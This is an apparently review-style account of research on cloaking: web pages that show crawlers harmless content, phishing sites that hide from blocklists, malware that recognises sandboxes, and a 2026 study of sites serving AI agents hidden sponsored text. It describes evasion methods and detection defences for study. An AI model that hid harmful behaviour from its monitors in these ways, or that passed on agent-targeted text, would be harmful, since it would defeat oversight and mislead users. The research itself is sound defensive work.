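Invernizzi and colleagues built a crawler to get past every check they had found. Its 11 profiles combined a basic fetching program, desktop Chrome and mobile Chrome with addresses on Google's network, in a data centre, in homes and on mobile networks. Some profiles arrived through a search and clicked on the page, and others did not. Each profile fetched each page three times, for 33 visits per page.

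The team compared the copies by their text, code structure, screenshots, embedded images, network requests and topics. Comparing topics helped distinguish cloaking from legitimate differences between devices, because the mobile and desktop versions of a news site look different but cover the same subjects. To account for ordinary changes to a page, the team also divided the difference between two profiles by the usual difference between visits from the same profile.

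The researchers trained and tested a classifier on 94,946 labelled addresses, made up of 75,079 popular sites, which they assumed did not cloak, and 19,867 shops selling counterfeit luxury goods. The classifier was 95.5% accurate, with a false-positive rate of 0.9%, but it missed 18% of the shops. The accuracy figure makes it look better than it is, because a classifier that flagged nothing would have scored 79%, the share of addresses labelled harmless. However, some of the supposed misses were shops that had closed or never cloaked, and some of the supposed false alarms were popular sites carrying cloaked advertisements.

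The strongest single sign of cloaking was a script that redirected the visitor to another domain. It appeared on 41.8% of the cloaked addresses and 0.62% of the others. No type of comparison was enough alone. Comparing page structure caught more cloaked pages than any other single type, but removing it from the full system reduced performance the least. Removing screenshots caused the largest increase in missed cloaked pages.

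The team also removed profiles one at a time. The system performed acceptably without the phone on a mobile network and the comparison of text and code, but removing anything more made it miss twice as many cloakers. False alarms stayed fairly low even with only a mobile browser, a desktop browser and a Google crawler, all running from Google's network and data centres.

Invernizzi and colleagues then tested 135,577 unlabelled addresses from Google searches and advertisements. They classified 11.7% of search results for luxury goods as cloaked, and 4.9% of advertisements for weight-loss products and popular mobile apps. They claimed only that these pages tried to evade Google's crawler, not that Google had failed to detect them.

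Search spammers and advertisers used different methods. About 61% of the cloaked advertisements changed the page's content without redirecting the visitor, compared with 22% of the cloaked search results. A scanner that compares only redirects, like the one Wang and Ma built, would miss most of these advertisements. Nearly half of the cloaked advertisements also depended on the visitor being able to run scripts, so a crawler that couldn't run them would have received only the harmless version.

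### How the detector could fail

Some of the detector's errors had ordinary causes. Invernizzi and colleagues set no time limit for completing the 33 visits, so a site could revise its content between them. Failed connections and the "checking your browser" screens that protect sites from floods of traffic also made harmless pages look different. On the counterfeit shops, random errors hid the cloaking instead, because visits from the same profile then differed as much as visits from different profiles. The team looked for signs that the shops caused these errors deliberately and found none.

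The classifier also needs new labelled examples as cloakers change their methods. A version that grouped similar cases without using labels missed 38.9% of the cloaked addresses and had a false-positive rate of 9.7%.

The authors expected cloakers to add more checks in the long run, such as showing the hidden page only to subscribers of a particular mobile carrier. Each new check makes detection harder, because the defender has to imitate another type of visitor. But the cloaker also loses any genuine customers who fail the check, since they never reach the scam. The authors recommended routinely reassessing the minimum set of profiles, but they doubted that defenders could keep up by imitation alone.

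### Comparing what real visitors receive

Their alternative was to compare the crawler's copy of a page with the copy a visitor receives. In one design, the search engine attaches a short digest of its crawler's copy to each link, and the visitor's browser warns them if the page it receives is very different. In another, the browser anonymously reports a digest of its own copy. The search engine crawls the page again if the two digests differ, and removes the link if they still do.

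Cloakers can't defeat either design by recognising crawlers, but Invernizzi and colleagues identified other weaknesses. A cloaker could keep the difference between what crawlers and users see small enough to pass as normal variation, although a less conspicuous offer would probably attract fewer clicks. A digest of a news page soon goes out of date. Malicious users could send false reports to get legitimate sites removed, and majority voting offers less protection to sites with few visitors. A digest of a page behind a login could also leak personal information.

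Duan, Wang and Lee (2017), in *Cloaker Catcher*, built a working version as a browser extension. Their server visits a page several times as a crawler and reduces each copy to two 64-bit fingerprints, one for the text and one for the structure. Similar pages get similar fingerprints, so the number of differing bits measures how different two copies are. The server groups the fingerprints and sends a summary to the browser, which compares them with the page it has received. It rejects the user's copy if, for every group,

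*d* − *R* − *μ* > *T* × *σ*

Here *d* is the distance from the user's copy to the centre of the group, and *μ* and *σ* are the average and spread of the distances within the group. *R* is a fixed allowance for harmless differences, such as advertisements that crawlers don't receive. *T* sets how much extra variation is acceptable. For text, *R* was 15 and *T* was 2.1. If a group has an average distance of 3 bits and a spread of 2, a copy fails if its distance is more than 22.2 bits. The limit is higher for pages that change more often.

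Using text and structure together, the system detected 97.1% of 1,195 cloaked pages and wrongly flagged 0.3% of 5,308 ordinary pages. These results don't show whether it beats the 11-profile crawler, because the two teams tested different pages. Duan and colleagues collected their test pages with automated browsers and did not use Google's addresses or real users. The test therefore doesn't measure how well the extension catches sites that sort visitors by network address, which was a main reason for building it.

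The extension only partly protects privacy. The page's content stays in the browser, but the prototype sends the page's address to the server whenever it needs a comparison, so the server could build a record of what each user visits over time. Duan and colleagues suggested batching requests so that the server couldn't tell which page a user had opened, but they did not implement this. The loss of privacy is smaller if the search engine's operator runs the server, because it often already knows which results users click on.

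Protection is also delayed when the server has no model of a page. The server returns nothing and starts crawling the page, by default five times at hourly intervals, so the first visitors are unprotected. Several hours may pass before the model is ready, and Wang and colleagues considered 12 hours enough for a cloaker to profit.

Checking advertisements through real visitors also avoids making advertisers pay for researchers' test clicks, because the extension checks clicks that the visitors were going to make anyway.

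### Why estimates of cloaking differ so much

Studies of Google have produced very different estimates of how common cloaking is:

| Study | What it sampled | Share that cloaked |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Results for trending terms, average to early May 2011 | 1.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Results for trending terms, highest day | 2.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | Results for drug terms, average | 9.4% |
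| Wang and colleagues | Results for the drug term with the most cloaking | 61% |
| Invernizzi and colleagues | Results for luxury goods | 11.7% |
| Invernizzi and colleagues | Advertisements for weight loss and mobile apps | 4.9% |
| Duan and colleagues | Results for terms prone to abuse | 2% |
| Duan and colleagues | Results for popular terms | 0.36% |
| Duan and colleagues | Advertisements for terms prone to abuse | 0.32% |
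| Duan and colleagues | Advertisements for popular terms | 0.07% |

The choice of search terms strongly affects how many cloaked results appear. However, the 2.2% figure is for the worst day for trending terms, while the 61% figure is for the worst single drug query. The median drug query had 7% cloaked results. The averages, 1.1% for trending terms and 9.4% for drug queries, are a fairer comparison and still differ more than eightfold. Wang and colleagues attributed the gap to how quickly trending terms change, which gives spammers little time to push a page up the rankings, whereas people search for the same drugs all year.

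Even small changes in the search terms can affect how much cloaking a study finds. When Wang and colleagues extended Google's trending terms with its autocomplete suggestions, the suggestions returned 3.5 times as many cloaked results as the original terms. There is less competition for longer phrases, so spammers can rank well for them more easily.

The table doesn't show whether cloaking rose or fell over the years, because the studies also used different detectors. Duan and colleagues confirmed their cases by hand and could miss sites that checked network addresses. They found only 24 cloaked advertisements, so their advertising figures are especially uncertain.

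A detector's flags are also less reliable when cloaking is rare. About 1.1% of search results for trending terms are cloaked, so if the 11-profile classifier kept the same error rates on those results, roughly half of its flags would be wrong.

A good list of search terms goes out of date. In *Beyond Classification Accuracy*, Karasawa, Takeshige and colleagues (2026) looked for fake shops aimed at Japanese users. Their six fixed searches stopped finding new sites by the second round after the initial search, so a defender who kept repeating them could easily have concluded that the fraud had stopped. A crawler that took new search terms from the suspicious pages found in each round had reached about 7.6 times as many sites by the end, partly because it used 20 new terms per round instead of six. The count includes sites that the classifier may have mislabelled, and it covers fake shops whether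 or not they cloak.

### Sites that treat AI agents differently

People increasingly ask AI agents to read web pages for them, which gives sites a new kind of visitor to deceive. Unlike victims of search cloaking, who see the page they land on, people who rely on an agent see only its answer. A site could therefore give the agent false or promotional text that it never shows to human visitors.

Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, looked for cloaking aimed at AI agents on the 10,000 most popular web domains in October 2026. They could make valid comparisons on 4,705 sites. They visited each page as Chrome and under 15 other identities, including the names that AI companies' agents and crawlers use, while keeping the network and the rest of the software the same. This control is necessary because sites may respond to many features of a crawler besides its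 name. *Beyond the Landing Page*, a 2026 comparison of automated crawlers with human browsing, cites evidence that common automation tools change what websites serve.

To allow for ordinary change, Chen and colleagues made three of their visits as Chrome, one of them at a random point in the sequence. They set their thresholds so that this extra Chrome visit would look altered on no more than 1% of sites. A simple comparison with a single Chrome copy flagged another Chrome visit on 7.2% of sites and visits under AI names on 7.7% to 8.9%, so nearly all of the apparent cloaking was ordinary change. The calibrated method wrongly flagged 0.9% of sites and found 97% of the differences that the researchers had planted on test pages.

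They found that sites mostly refused AI agents and rarely deceived them:

| Identity | Sites that refused it | Sites that altered the page |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| ChatGPT's page fetcher | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Claude's page fetcher | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI's training crawler | 26.2% | 4.3% |

Sites altered pages for the unknown bot almost as often as for the AI names, so most alterations were not aimed at AI in particular. Many refusals probably came from defences against impersonation. Chen and colleagues had only pretended to be Claude's fetcher, and when they asked the real one to retrieve 180 pages that had refused them, it received 77%. Researchers who impersonate an AI fetcher can therefore mistake a security check for discrimination against AI.

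Only four sites sent agents text that was addressed to AI systems and not sent to browsers. Three served documentation or a note for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, included a bank's sponsored copy in the page it gave every AI identity, but not in the page it gave human visitors and Google's search crawler. Chen and colleagues considered this the clearest case of cloaking aimed at agents they had observed.

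Differences in content can change what an agent tells its user. The researchers had six language models answer questions from the agent's copy of a page and from the browser's copy, and another model judged whether the answers differed in substance. The share of pages with such differences was 31 to 60 percentage points higher when the site had replaced the agent's page with different content than when both copies came from ordinary browser visits.

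The four sites are probably an undercount, because Chen and colleagues could not send requests from the AI companies' own addresses and the only real fetcher they tested was Anthropic's. They could have missed a site that showed its deceptive text only to verified agents, just as Wu and Davison could have missed sites that checked network addresses in 2006. The companies can check for such sites themselves. Chen and colleagues recommend that an answer engine also fetch each page as a browser and flag any text that appears only in the engine's copy.

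## Field experiments with planted phishing pages

A crawling study can count only the cloaked pages its crawler recognises, so it misses the best-hidden ones. Some researchers avoid this problem by building their own harmless imitations of phishing pages (pages that pose as a bank or payment company to collect passwords). They add cloaking to some, report the pages to the organisations that maintain browsers' blocklists, and record when browsers begin to show warnings.

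Planting phishing pages gives a better measure of what cloaking achieves than studying criminals' pages does. An outsider who finds a criminal's page rarely knows when it went up or when a blocklist operator first heard about it. If the page has survived for days, its cloaking may have worked, or nobody may have reported it. Researchers who plant pages decide when each one goes up and when to report it, and they control everything else in the experiment except the detector. If two groups of pages differ only in their cloaking, any consistent difference in blocking is the effect of the cloaking.

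### Cloaking halved the chance of a warning

Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2019), in *PhishFarm*, ran the first controlled experiment of this kind. They planted 2,380 sites, each on a new domain, and reported groups of them to ten anti-phishing bodies. Oest and colleagues had permission to imitate PayPal, and they gave each site one of six filters copied from real phishing software. One filter let everybody in, as a control. The others admitted:

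- only phones;
- only desktop computers in the United States;
- only desktop computers outside the United States;
- only visitors who were not on a list of known crawler addresses;
- only browsers that ran scripts.

One of the researchers gives the overall results in a slide deck, Doupé, in *Wild Wild Phish*:

| | Uncloaked sites | Cloaked sites |
|---|---|---|
| Crawlers retrieved the phishing page | 97.4% | 61.4% |
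| At least one browser blocked the site | 49.4% | 23.0% |
| Mean time until blocking | 126 minutes | 238 minutes |
| Mean requests per site | 334 | 162 |

Cloaking halved a site's chance of being blocked and nearly doubled the mean time before it was blocked. That mean is an underestimate because it excludes sites that no browser ever blocked. Cloaking doesn't explain every failure to block a site. Of the cloaked sites, crawlers retrieved the phishing page from 61.4%, but browsers blocked only 23.0%. Half of the sites without cloaking were not blocked either.

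How well a filter worked depended on who received the report. Google never blocked the sites that admitted only American visitors. Reports of sites that shut Americans out never led to blocking when they went to certain recipients, including the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body that shares reports among its members. The filter that used a list of crawler addresses worked mainly for the first 12 hours. No browser ever blocked the sites that admitted only phones.

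The experiment also uncovered a fault unrelated to cloaking. Chrome, Safari and Firefox on phones showed no phishing warnings from mid-2017 to late 2018, according to Naked Security's *Google-protected mobile browsers were open to phishing for over a year*. Google's mobile blocking improved greatly after the researchers disclosed the fault.

### From the report to the warning

A weakness of PhishFarm was that it reported each group of sites to only one organization, so a site could escape blocklisting because its cloaking worked or because most blocklist operators didn't know about it. *PhishTime* (Oest, Safaei and colleagues, 2020) separated these two causes by reporting most of its sites to several organizations at once.

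The researchers also based their evasion techniques on what criminals were currently using. Out of 4,393 real phishing addresses that imitated PayPal, they found 183 that blocklists had failed to block promptly. At least 146 of these used cloaking on the server. In 177 cases, the link in the phishing message led to a different address, which redirected the victim to the phishing page.

Over nine months the team planted 2,862 sites, in groups of 54 that shared one type of evasion. They registered the domains six months ahead and named them with random English words, so that neither their age nor their names would look suspicious. They checked six desktop browsers at least every ten minutes for a week. The pages discarded anything a visitor typed, and the team sent the full addresses only to anti-phishing organizations.

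Google's blocklist, which covered about 80% of desktop users at the time, gave these results on desktop computers:

| Evasion | Sites blocked within a week | Average time to block |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% | 57 minutes |
| Phones only | 100% | 55 minutes |
| Page appears only if scripts run | 88.3% | 1 h 3 min |
| Refuses known crawler addresses | 100% | 1 h 37 min |
| Phone or script filter, plus a link shortener | 86.1% | 2 h 58 min |
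| Phone or script filter, plus a redirect from another domain | 88.9% | 2 h 48 min |
| The same, plus refusing known crawler addresses | 84.3% | 2 h 43 min |

Opera was slightly faster on plain sites, at 55 minutes, but blocked only 60.5% of them. A single filter now made little difference on desktop computers. Google's blocklist blocked every site that used the phones-only filter, which had evaded every blocklist in PhishFarm. Combining a filter with a redirect was more effective, roughly tripling the delay before blocking.

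Google blocked the redirect links at least an hour before it blocked the phishing pages they led to, but a phisher can generate any number of new links to the same page. The team could also reuse domains. When it put new pages on domains it had already used, Google immediately blocked only 4.3% of the addresses.

Google's desktop blocklist covered all of the phone-only sites, but Chrome and Safari on phones still blocked none of them. The warnings therefore appeared only on desktops, which couldn't open the pages.

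Some of the percentages in the table are low mainly because of a fault in PayPal's detection system. Google's coverage of plain sites fell from 100% in the two earlier rounds to 64.8% in September 2019. The researchers traced most of the drop to PayPal's system, which had largely stopped sending crawlers to the sites they reported. PayPal acknowledged the fault and fixed it. Without a steady supply of known phishing pages, it would have been hard to tell this fault from a month with little phishing.

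### Why a delay of two hours matters

Phishing victims arrive early, so a delay of two or three hours matters even for a site that ends up on the blocklist. An extra hour before detection helps the evader almost as much as escaping detection altogether. According to earlier research cited in *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues, 2024), blocklists come too late for 75% of victims. *PhishTime* cites an estimate that a delay like the one its redirects caused can produce up to 20% more victims.

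Average delays can mislead when many sites are never blocked, as one of the PhishTime experiments shows. People who report a phishing page usually send only its address. The blocklist's crawler visits, gets the harmless version and may close the case. In 2019 Google released a browser extension that also sends a screenshot, the page's code and details of the visit. Oest and colleagues planted 108 sites that admitted only American visitors, and reported half of them each way:

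| | Address only | Address with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sites Google blocked | 20.4% | 90.7% |
| Median time to block | 38 minutes | 10 h 13 min |

Reports with evidence got more sites blocked than reports with only an address, although their median time to blocking was much longer. The median for address-only reports covers just the 11 easy sites that Google blocked, and leaves out the 43 it never blocked. By the fifth hour, reports with evidence had led to just as many blocked sites, and they continued to add more for the rest of the day. If each blocked site was blocked at the median time, the average site stayed open for about 134 hours of the week when reported by address alone, and about 25 hours when reported with evidence. The team ran this comparison only once, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

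Including evidence in a report helps because the reporter has already seen what victims see. The evidence can be compared with what the crawler sees, and the cloaker can't withdraw it. After these reports, Google's crawlers also visited more often and over a longer period, and the filters blocked them less. The method depends on somebody opening the page and recognising it as fraud, so it can't protect the first victims.

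APWG's *Phish Farm Block List Latency Monitoring* proposes to record how long browsers take to block each phishing address that APWG members report, and when each site goes offline. These records would show which sites disappear before any browser blocks them.

### Pages that wait for a human

The filters described so far mostly run on the server, which examines each request and varies its response accordingly. In client-side cloaking, the server sends everyone the same code, and a script in the visitor's browser controls what is displayed. The page may stay blank until the visitor moves the mouse, clicks a button or passes a bot check.

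Zhang, Oest and colleagues (2021), in *CrawlPhish*, looked for cloaking scripts on 112,005 reported phishing sites from 2018 and 2019. Because the crawler receives the script, their system could force the code down every possible path without meeting the script's conditions. It then compared screenshots of the outcomes. It wrongly flagged 1.45% of uncloaked sites and missed 1.75% of cloaked ones.

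Client-side cloaking appeared on 31.3% of the phishing sites studied. The share rose from 23.3% in 2018 to 33.7% in 2019, though some of the rise may reflect a change in which companies phishers were imitating. The share of cloaked sites that required some human action grew from 40% to 61%. A fifth of the distinct versions of the cloaking code accounted for about three quarters of the cloaked sites, so a defender who learns to recognise one version can catch many sites.

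Browsers blocked few planted pages that hid their phishing content until a visitor acted, which shows why phishers were adopting this technique. Zhang and colleagues made 150 such pages, with 50 each that waited for mouse movement, a click on a fake CAPTCHA, or permission to show notifications. The researchers reported the pages to six anti-phishing organizations and watched Chrome, Opera and Edge for a week. Chrome and Opera blocked none. Edge blocked 21 of the fake CAPTCHA pages, because Microsoft's system mistook their scrambled code for malware. In PhishTime, which tested 324 sites of this type, Google and Opera also blocked none, and Microsoft blocked some of the fake CAPTCHA pages because of the same error.

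Each check an evader adds can also turn away victims. Zhang and colleagues measured this effect by paying 1,000 people to open three pages that hid the words "Hello World" behind the same checks. Of the 879 with usable results, all saw the text behind the mouse check, 97.7% behind the robot test and 42.6% behind the notification request. Most of those who didn't see it behind the notification request had refused permission. These figures could be too high or too low for real victims, because paid testers have less reason to be cautious than someone about to enter a password, but also less reason to persist than someone who believes their account is in danger.

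A phishing page cloaked behind a notification request can reach more people than a plain page, even though only 42.6% of visitors get through. If visitors arrive at a steady rate, the cloaked page has to stay open 2.3 times as long to reach as many people. Google took 57 minutes to block a plain page, so the cloaked one would catch up after about two and a quarter hours, and the planted ones lasted the full week. The mouse movement check turned away no visitors, so its use will spread unless detectors learn to pass it.

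### What planted pages cannot show

Planted pages have no real victims and aren't sent out in millions of emails, so spam filters don't flag them and customers don't report them. A blocklist may therefore do better against real campaigns than in the experiment. It may also do worse, because researchers report their own pages immediately and criminals don't. The PhishTime pages all imitated the same company and kept the same design for nine months, so a blocklist could have learned to recognise them.

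These experiments don't measure false positives, because every planted page is a phishing page. An operator that blocked every new domain would have looked perfect in the results. The experiments also don't measure how common each type of evasion is, which still requires counts such as CrawlPhish's.

Planted pages also don't adapt. A criminal whose page is blocked after an hour can change the filter and try again, while the researchers keep each page the same so that the comparison stays fair. The results therefore show how well a detector handles existing evasion techniques. Judging a new defence also requires working out how evaders would respond to it.

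### Browsers that pose as crawlers

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, proposed a browser extension, Spartacus, that makes an ordinary user look like a crawler. It adds a word typical of crawlers to the description the browser sends with each request, and leaves out which page the user came from. A cloaked phishing site then mistakes the user for an investigator and sends an error message or a harmless page. This protects the user even on the first visit to a site that nobody has reported.

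From November 2020 to July 2021 the researchers sent automated browsers to 160,728 reported phishing addresses, once with the extension and once without. On 82.3% of them the browser with Spartacus received a different page that contained nothing suspicious. For 45,526 of the sites they also checked whether Google's blocklist or VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of many antivirus scanners, detected them within five days:

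| | Blocklist or scanners detected it | Neither detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Site hid its phishing page from Spartacus | 16,698 | 24,154 |
| Site showed its phishing page | 4,598 | 76 |

Spartacus and existing detection systems each protected against sites that the other missed. Existing systems detected 47% of the sites and Spartacus avoided 90%. Only 76 sites got past both, and inspection showed that these weren't phishing. Half of the sites that didn't hide from Spartacus were detected within 22 minutes. For detected sites that did hide, the median detection time was 154 minutes.

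The extension could also disrupt legitimate websites. When the researchers tried it on 629,843 popular sites, 0.48% refused the browser or changed their layout. The differences they examined from a smaller run were mostly cosmetic. The 0.48% figure is probably too low today, because sites have clearly become more likely to refuse visitors that resemble crawlers. Many popular sites refused the AI fetchers that Chen and colleagues imitated in 2026, although those fetchers were openly identified as bots, whereas Spartacus adds only a word to a normal browser description.

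### Would the dilemma survive wide adoption?

Zhang and colleagues argue that Spartacus puts phishers in a dilemma. If they keep hiding their pages from visitors that look like crawlers, they can't phish anyone who uses Spartacus. If they stop hiding, real crawlers receive the phishing page and blocklists catch it quickly. The 82.3% figure comes from phishers who had never heard of the extension, so it doesn't test this argument.

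Their detection times allow a rough test. Suppose victims arrive at a steady rate and a share *s* of them use Spartacus. A cloaked site reaches the remaining victims for 154 minutes, and an uncloaked site reaches all of them for 22. Cloaking is still the better choice as long as

(1 − *s*) × 154 > 22

which holds until *s* reaches six sevenths, or about 86%. Below that level the phisher does best to carry on cloaking and give up the Spartacus users. This is good for those users, whose protection doesn't depend on how many others have it. But it also means that the dilemma would not push phishers into the open until nearly everybody had installed the extension. The real threshold is probably higher still, because the calculation leaves out the many cloaked sites that were never detected.

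Phishers could also recognise crawlers more precisely, so that a disguised user no longer matches. Zhang and colleagues reply that a real crawler can easily avoid a narrow rule by changing its description slightly. Network addresses are harder to disguise, since crawlers tend to run from data centres and users from homes. Spartacus can route a user's traffic through a data centre, and in a test of 8,474 phishing sites this alone made 89% hide their content. It also lets whoever runs the relay monitor the user's browsing, so the researchers left it off by default. Alternatively, crawlers could move to home connections and look like users, and phishers would again be unable to block crawlers without also blocking users.

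A more serious option for phishers is to wait for a human action such as a button click, which a Spartacus user can perform as well as anyone else. Zhang and colleagues answer that robot tests put victims off and that forced execution can expose the scripts. The first answer is hard to reconcile with the *CrawlPhish* user study, in which 97.7% of people got through the robot test. The second holds only if blocklist operators use such methods, and Google and Opera apparently did not at the time of the planted experiments. Phishers face the dilemma only if crawlers can do whatever a victim can do. Until they can, wide adoption of Spartacus would mostly move phishers from one type of cloaking to another.

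### Crawlers that choose their disguise

A crawler can also try to look like the particular victims a phisher is after. Invernizzi and colleagues used 11 fixed profiles and doubted that imitation could keep pace with cloakers. Nakano, Koide and Chiba (2025), in *PhishParrot*, use a language model to pick a profile for each site:

1. The crawler makes a simple first visit and records the domain's registration, the server's responses and the page's structure.
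2. It searches a database for similar sites, including visits that reached a phishing page and visits that met cloaking.
3. The language model compares these cases and suggests a browser, a country and a type of network.
4. The crawler returns with that profile and passes what it receives to a phishing detector.

A test of PhishParrot in March 2025 covered 32,487 suspicious addresses. One detector's accuracy was 58.9% when a standard crawler fetched the pages, 64.4% when the crawler used a random user profile, and 92.7% when it used a profile suggested by PhishParrot. Most of the gain therefore came from imitating the right user rather than just any ordinary user. More than half of the suggested profiles used a home connection in Japan. The language model cost about $0.002 per address, and the process took around six seconds longer than a standard visit.

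These figures need some caution because Nakano and colleagues counted an address as phishing if at least five VirusTotal scanners flagged it as malicious within a week, and cloaking can hide pages from those scanners too. When Peng, Yang and colleagues planted imitation PayPal and tax-office pages for *Opening the Blackbox of VirusTotal* (2019), even the best scanners missed 30% of them. If PhishParrot uncovered a page that cloaking had hidden from the scanners, the test would have counted that detection as a mistake.

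Cloaking also can't easily explain one of PhishParrot's results. The share of phishing pages the detector caught rose from 61.9% to 95.0%, as expected if it was getting past cloaking filters. But the share of harmless pages it correctly passed rose even more, from 52.4% to 89.6%, and harmless pages have no phishing content to reveal. Something other than cloaking probably accounts for part of the improvement. A test on planted pages would avoid both problems, because the researchers would know which pages were phishing and what each one was hiding. PhishParrot also can't handle sites that require a human action, the type that evaded blocklists best in 2019.

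### Checking inside the victim's browser

Chrome also runs a small classifier in the browser that examines the page the user has opened, so a site can't avoid it by recognising crawlers. If the page's score is high enough, Chrome warns the user and reports the page to Google, which may add it to the blocklist for everybody else.

Pourmohamad and colleagues used planted sites between 2020 and 2023 to test how much detection inside Chrome adds to the blocklist. In the first two rounds the classifier had little effect, and the blocklist mainly picked up sites that somebody had reported. Results improved after Google added a model that classifies pages by their appearance. In April 2023 the blocklist covered 10% of uncloaked sites within an hour and 51% within a week, but it missed most cloaked sites. These rates are far below PhishTime's, but they don't show that blocklists have got worse, because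 PhishTime reported most of its sites to several bodies at once, whereas this experiment focused on detection inside Chrome.

The classifier also missed some phishing pages that it did receive, and it consistently failed to flag those without a login form. It has to be small and fast enough to run on any user's computer, and the researchers confirmed that phishers could get past it by changing a page's content, without hiding the page.

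## Malware observed in more than one environment

A malicious program may do nothing harmful while analysts examine it, just as a phishing page may look harmless until a visitor clicks. Cohen proved that no method of detecting malware from its code can be perfect, and reading the code often helps little because malware authors compress or encrypt it so that it unpacks only when it runs. Analysts therefore run the program in a sandbox.

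Some malware first checks for signs that it is being analysed, such as analysis tools, virtual hardware, unusually little memory, or operations that take longer than they should. If it finds any, it exits or does something harmless. Otherwise it attacks. Researchers call this a split personality. The sandboxes used to analyse malware are hard to disguise because most run on virtual machines, which imitate a computer in software, and because recording a program's behaviour slows the program down.

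Defenders can hide these signs only if they know about them. They can instead run the program in several environments and compare its behavior, much as split-view comparison does with web pages. This can expose a split personality even if nobody knows which signs the malware looks for. It works only if the malware attacks in at least one of the environments and the defender can tell evasion from other causes of different behavior.

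### Replaying the same inputs

In *Efficient Detection of Split Personalities in Malware* (2010), Balzarotti, Cova and colleagues showed that running a program twice and comparing its behaviour is an unreliable way to tell whether it checks for virtual machines. They tested ten malware samples known not to make such checks. They ran each sample in two environments with identical copies of Windows, and five behaved differently. A program's behaviour can depend on the time, the files it finds or the replies it gets from the internet, and these can change between runs.

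Their solution was to give the program the same inputs both times:

1. Run the program on a reference system and record its system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, together with the answers.
2. Run it again in the sandbox and supply the recorded answers.
3. Compare the system calls from the two runs.

Since the program receives the same answers in each environment, any remaining difference should come from how the processor executes instructions or how long they take. Checking execution and timing are two of the main ways to recognise a sandbox.

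With replay, all ten samples behaved the same in both environments. The tool flagged all ten samples in a second group, which the researchers chose because their packing software was known to recognise the sandbox's emulator or fail on it. Some of those samples may therefore have crashed without trying to evade anything. Each test used only ten samples, and a tool that erred on one sample in five would still have about an 11% chance of getting all ten right.

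Replay added about 1% to the running time on average, although each sample has to run twice. In one comparison, a small task took 1.6 seconds on the reference system; 4.3 seconds in Anubis, the researchers' sandbox; and 77 seconds in Ether, an analysis system designed to be undetectable. Balzarotti and colleagues proposed using replay as a filter, so that only flagged samples would need a slow system such as Ether.

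A malware author could easily disrupt the replay, for instance by splitting the program into several processes. But this would usually produce a difference between the two runs, so the sample would be flagged for closer examination. The tool is more vulnerable to malware that waits until the recording has finished, or that recognises both environments and stays harmless in each. The second weakness mattered in these tests because both environments were virtual.

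### Adding a physical machine

*BareCloud* (Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel, 2014) ran each malware sample on a physical computer, which served as the reference, and in three other systems: Anubis, Ether and a sandbox on an ordinary virtual machine. The physical computers had no monitoring software for malware to find, so the researchers compared the contents of the disk before and after each run and recorded network traffic from outside the computer.

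Running malware on physical hardware and observing only its disk changes and network traffic makes the computer harder to recognise but reveals less about the program. A sample that changed nothing on the disk and sent nothing over the network would appear to have done nothing. The researchers also had to restore a clean disk after every run, and they couldn't shorten a program's waiting time as some sandboxes do. Physical hardware also has fixed identifying details, so a malware author who learned them could recognise the system.

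For BareCloud, Kirat and colleagues tried to reduce accidental differences without replaying inputs. They installed the same software on all four systems, started each sample on them at the same time, and gave identical replies to certain network requests. They also compared behaviour at several levels of detail. If a sample created a file with a random name, the comparison would still show that it had created a file on each system, even though the names differed.

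For each sample, the comparison produced three distances, *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃, between its behaviour on the physical machine and in each of the other systems. A distance of 0 means identical behaviour and 1 means completely different behaviour. The researchers combined them into one score:

deviation = √((*d*₁² + *d*₂² + *d*₃²) / 3)

A sample had to score above 0.84 to be flagged. That threshold is high enough to miss a sample that behaved completely differently in two of the systems and identically in the third, which would score only 0.82.

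Kirat and colleagues chose the threshold using 111 samples they had confirmed as evasive and 119 non-evasive ones. At a threshold of 0.84, every flag was correct, but the system caught only 40.2% of the evasive samples. At 0.70, it caught more than half of them, with precision above 98%. The older method of comparing behaviour as one flat list never got above 88.5% precision.

They then ran 110,005 recent samples and flagged 5,835. The table gives the number of flagged samples that made no lasting changes and sent no traffic in each system, although they did so in at least one other:

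| System | Inactive samples | Share of flagged samples |
|---|---|---|
| Anubis | 4,947 | 85% |
| Ether | 4,562 | 78% |
| Ordinary virtual machine | 3,576 | 61% |
| All three | 2,530 | 43% |

Comparing only virtual systems would have missed the 2,530 samples that were active only on the physical machine. Most of the flagged samples also did nothing in Ether, which weakens the case for the plan to send suspicious samples there for closer examination.

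The researchers couldn't measure precision in the large run because they didn't know which samples were actually evasive. The perfect precision in the smaller test is weak evidence, because even with a 1% false-positive rate there would be a 30% chance of no errors among 119 samples. The same rate would produce about 1,000 false flags in the large run. The 5,835 samples also don't show how common evasion is, because the researchers selected samples partly by how active they were in Anubis, and the threshold missed most of the evasive ones.

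### Counting evasive malware

*Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (Maffia, Nisi and colleagues, 2021) measured how common evasion was by running 183,340 Windows programs. The study's tool recognised 53 publicly documented techniques in seven categories. These included checks for virtual machines, checks for debuggers (tools that let an analyst stop a program and inspect it) and attempts to detect the sandbox by timing. If a technique would have exposed the tool, the tool gave the program a false answer so that it would keep running and reveal any further techniques.

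| Programs | Share that used an evasive technique |
|---|---|
| Malware from 2016 | 32.0% |
| Malware from 2017 | 32.0% |
| Malware from 2018 | 29.8% |
| Malware from 2019 | 35.8% |
| Malware from 2020 | 40.4% |
| Malware from targeted attacks | 29.6% |
| Harmless programs | 8.4% |

The shares exclude programs that failed to start, which were about 15% of the malware and half of the harmless programs. Most of the increase came after 2018. Malware from targeted attacks was no more evasive than other malware. Evasive samples used about two techniques on average, though a few used more than ten.

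The 40% figure counts malware that obstructs analysis, whether or not it has a split personality. The most common technique in the yearly samples was to erase information that helps analysts examine a program's memory. A program that does this can still behave the same on every computer. On the other hand, the tool could find only documented techniques, so the study would have missed any new ones.

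Earlier estimates ranged from 0.03% to 81.4%. Maffia and colleagues collected them, and much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted:

| Year | What the study counted | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Less malicious behaviour under a debugger or in a virtual machine | 40% |
| 2009 | Techniques aimed specifically at Anubis | 0.03% |
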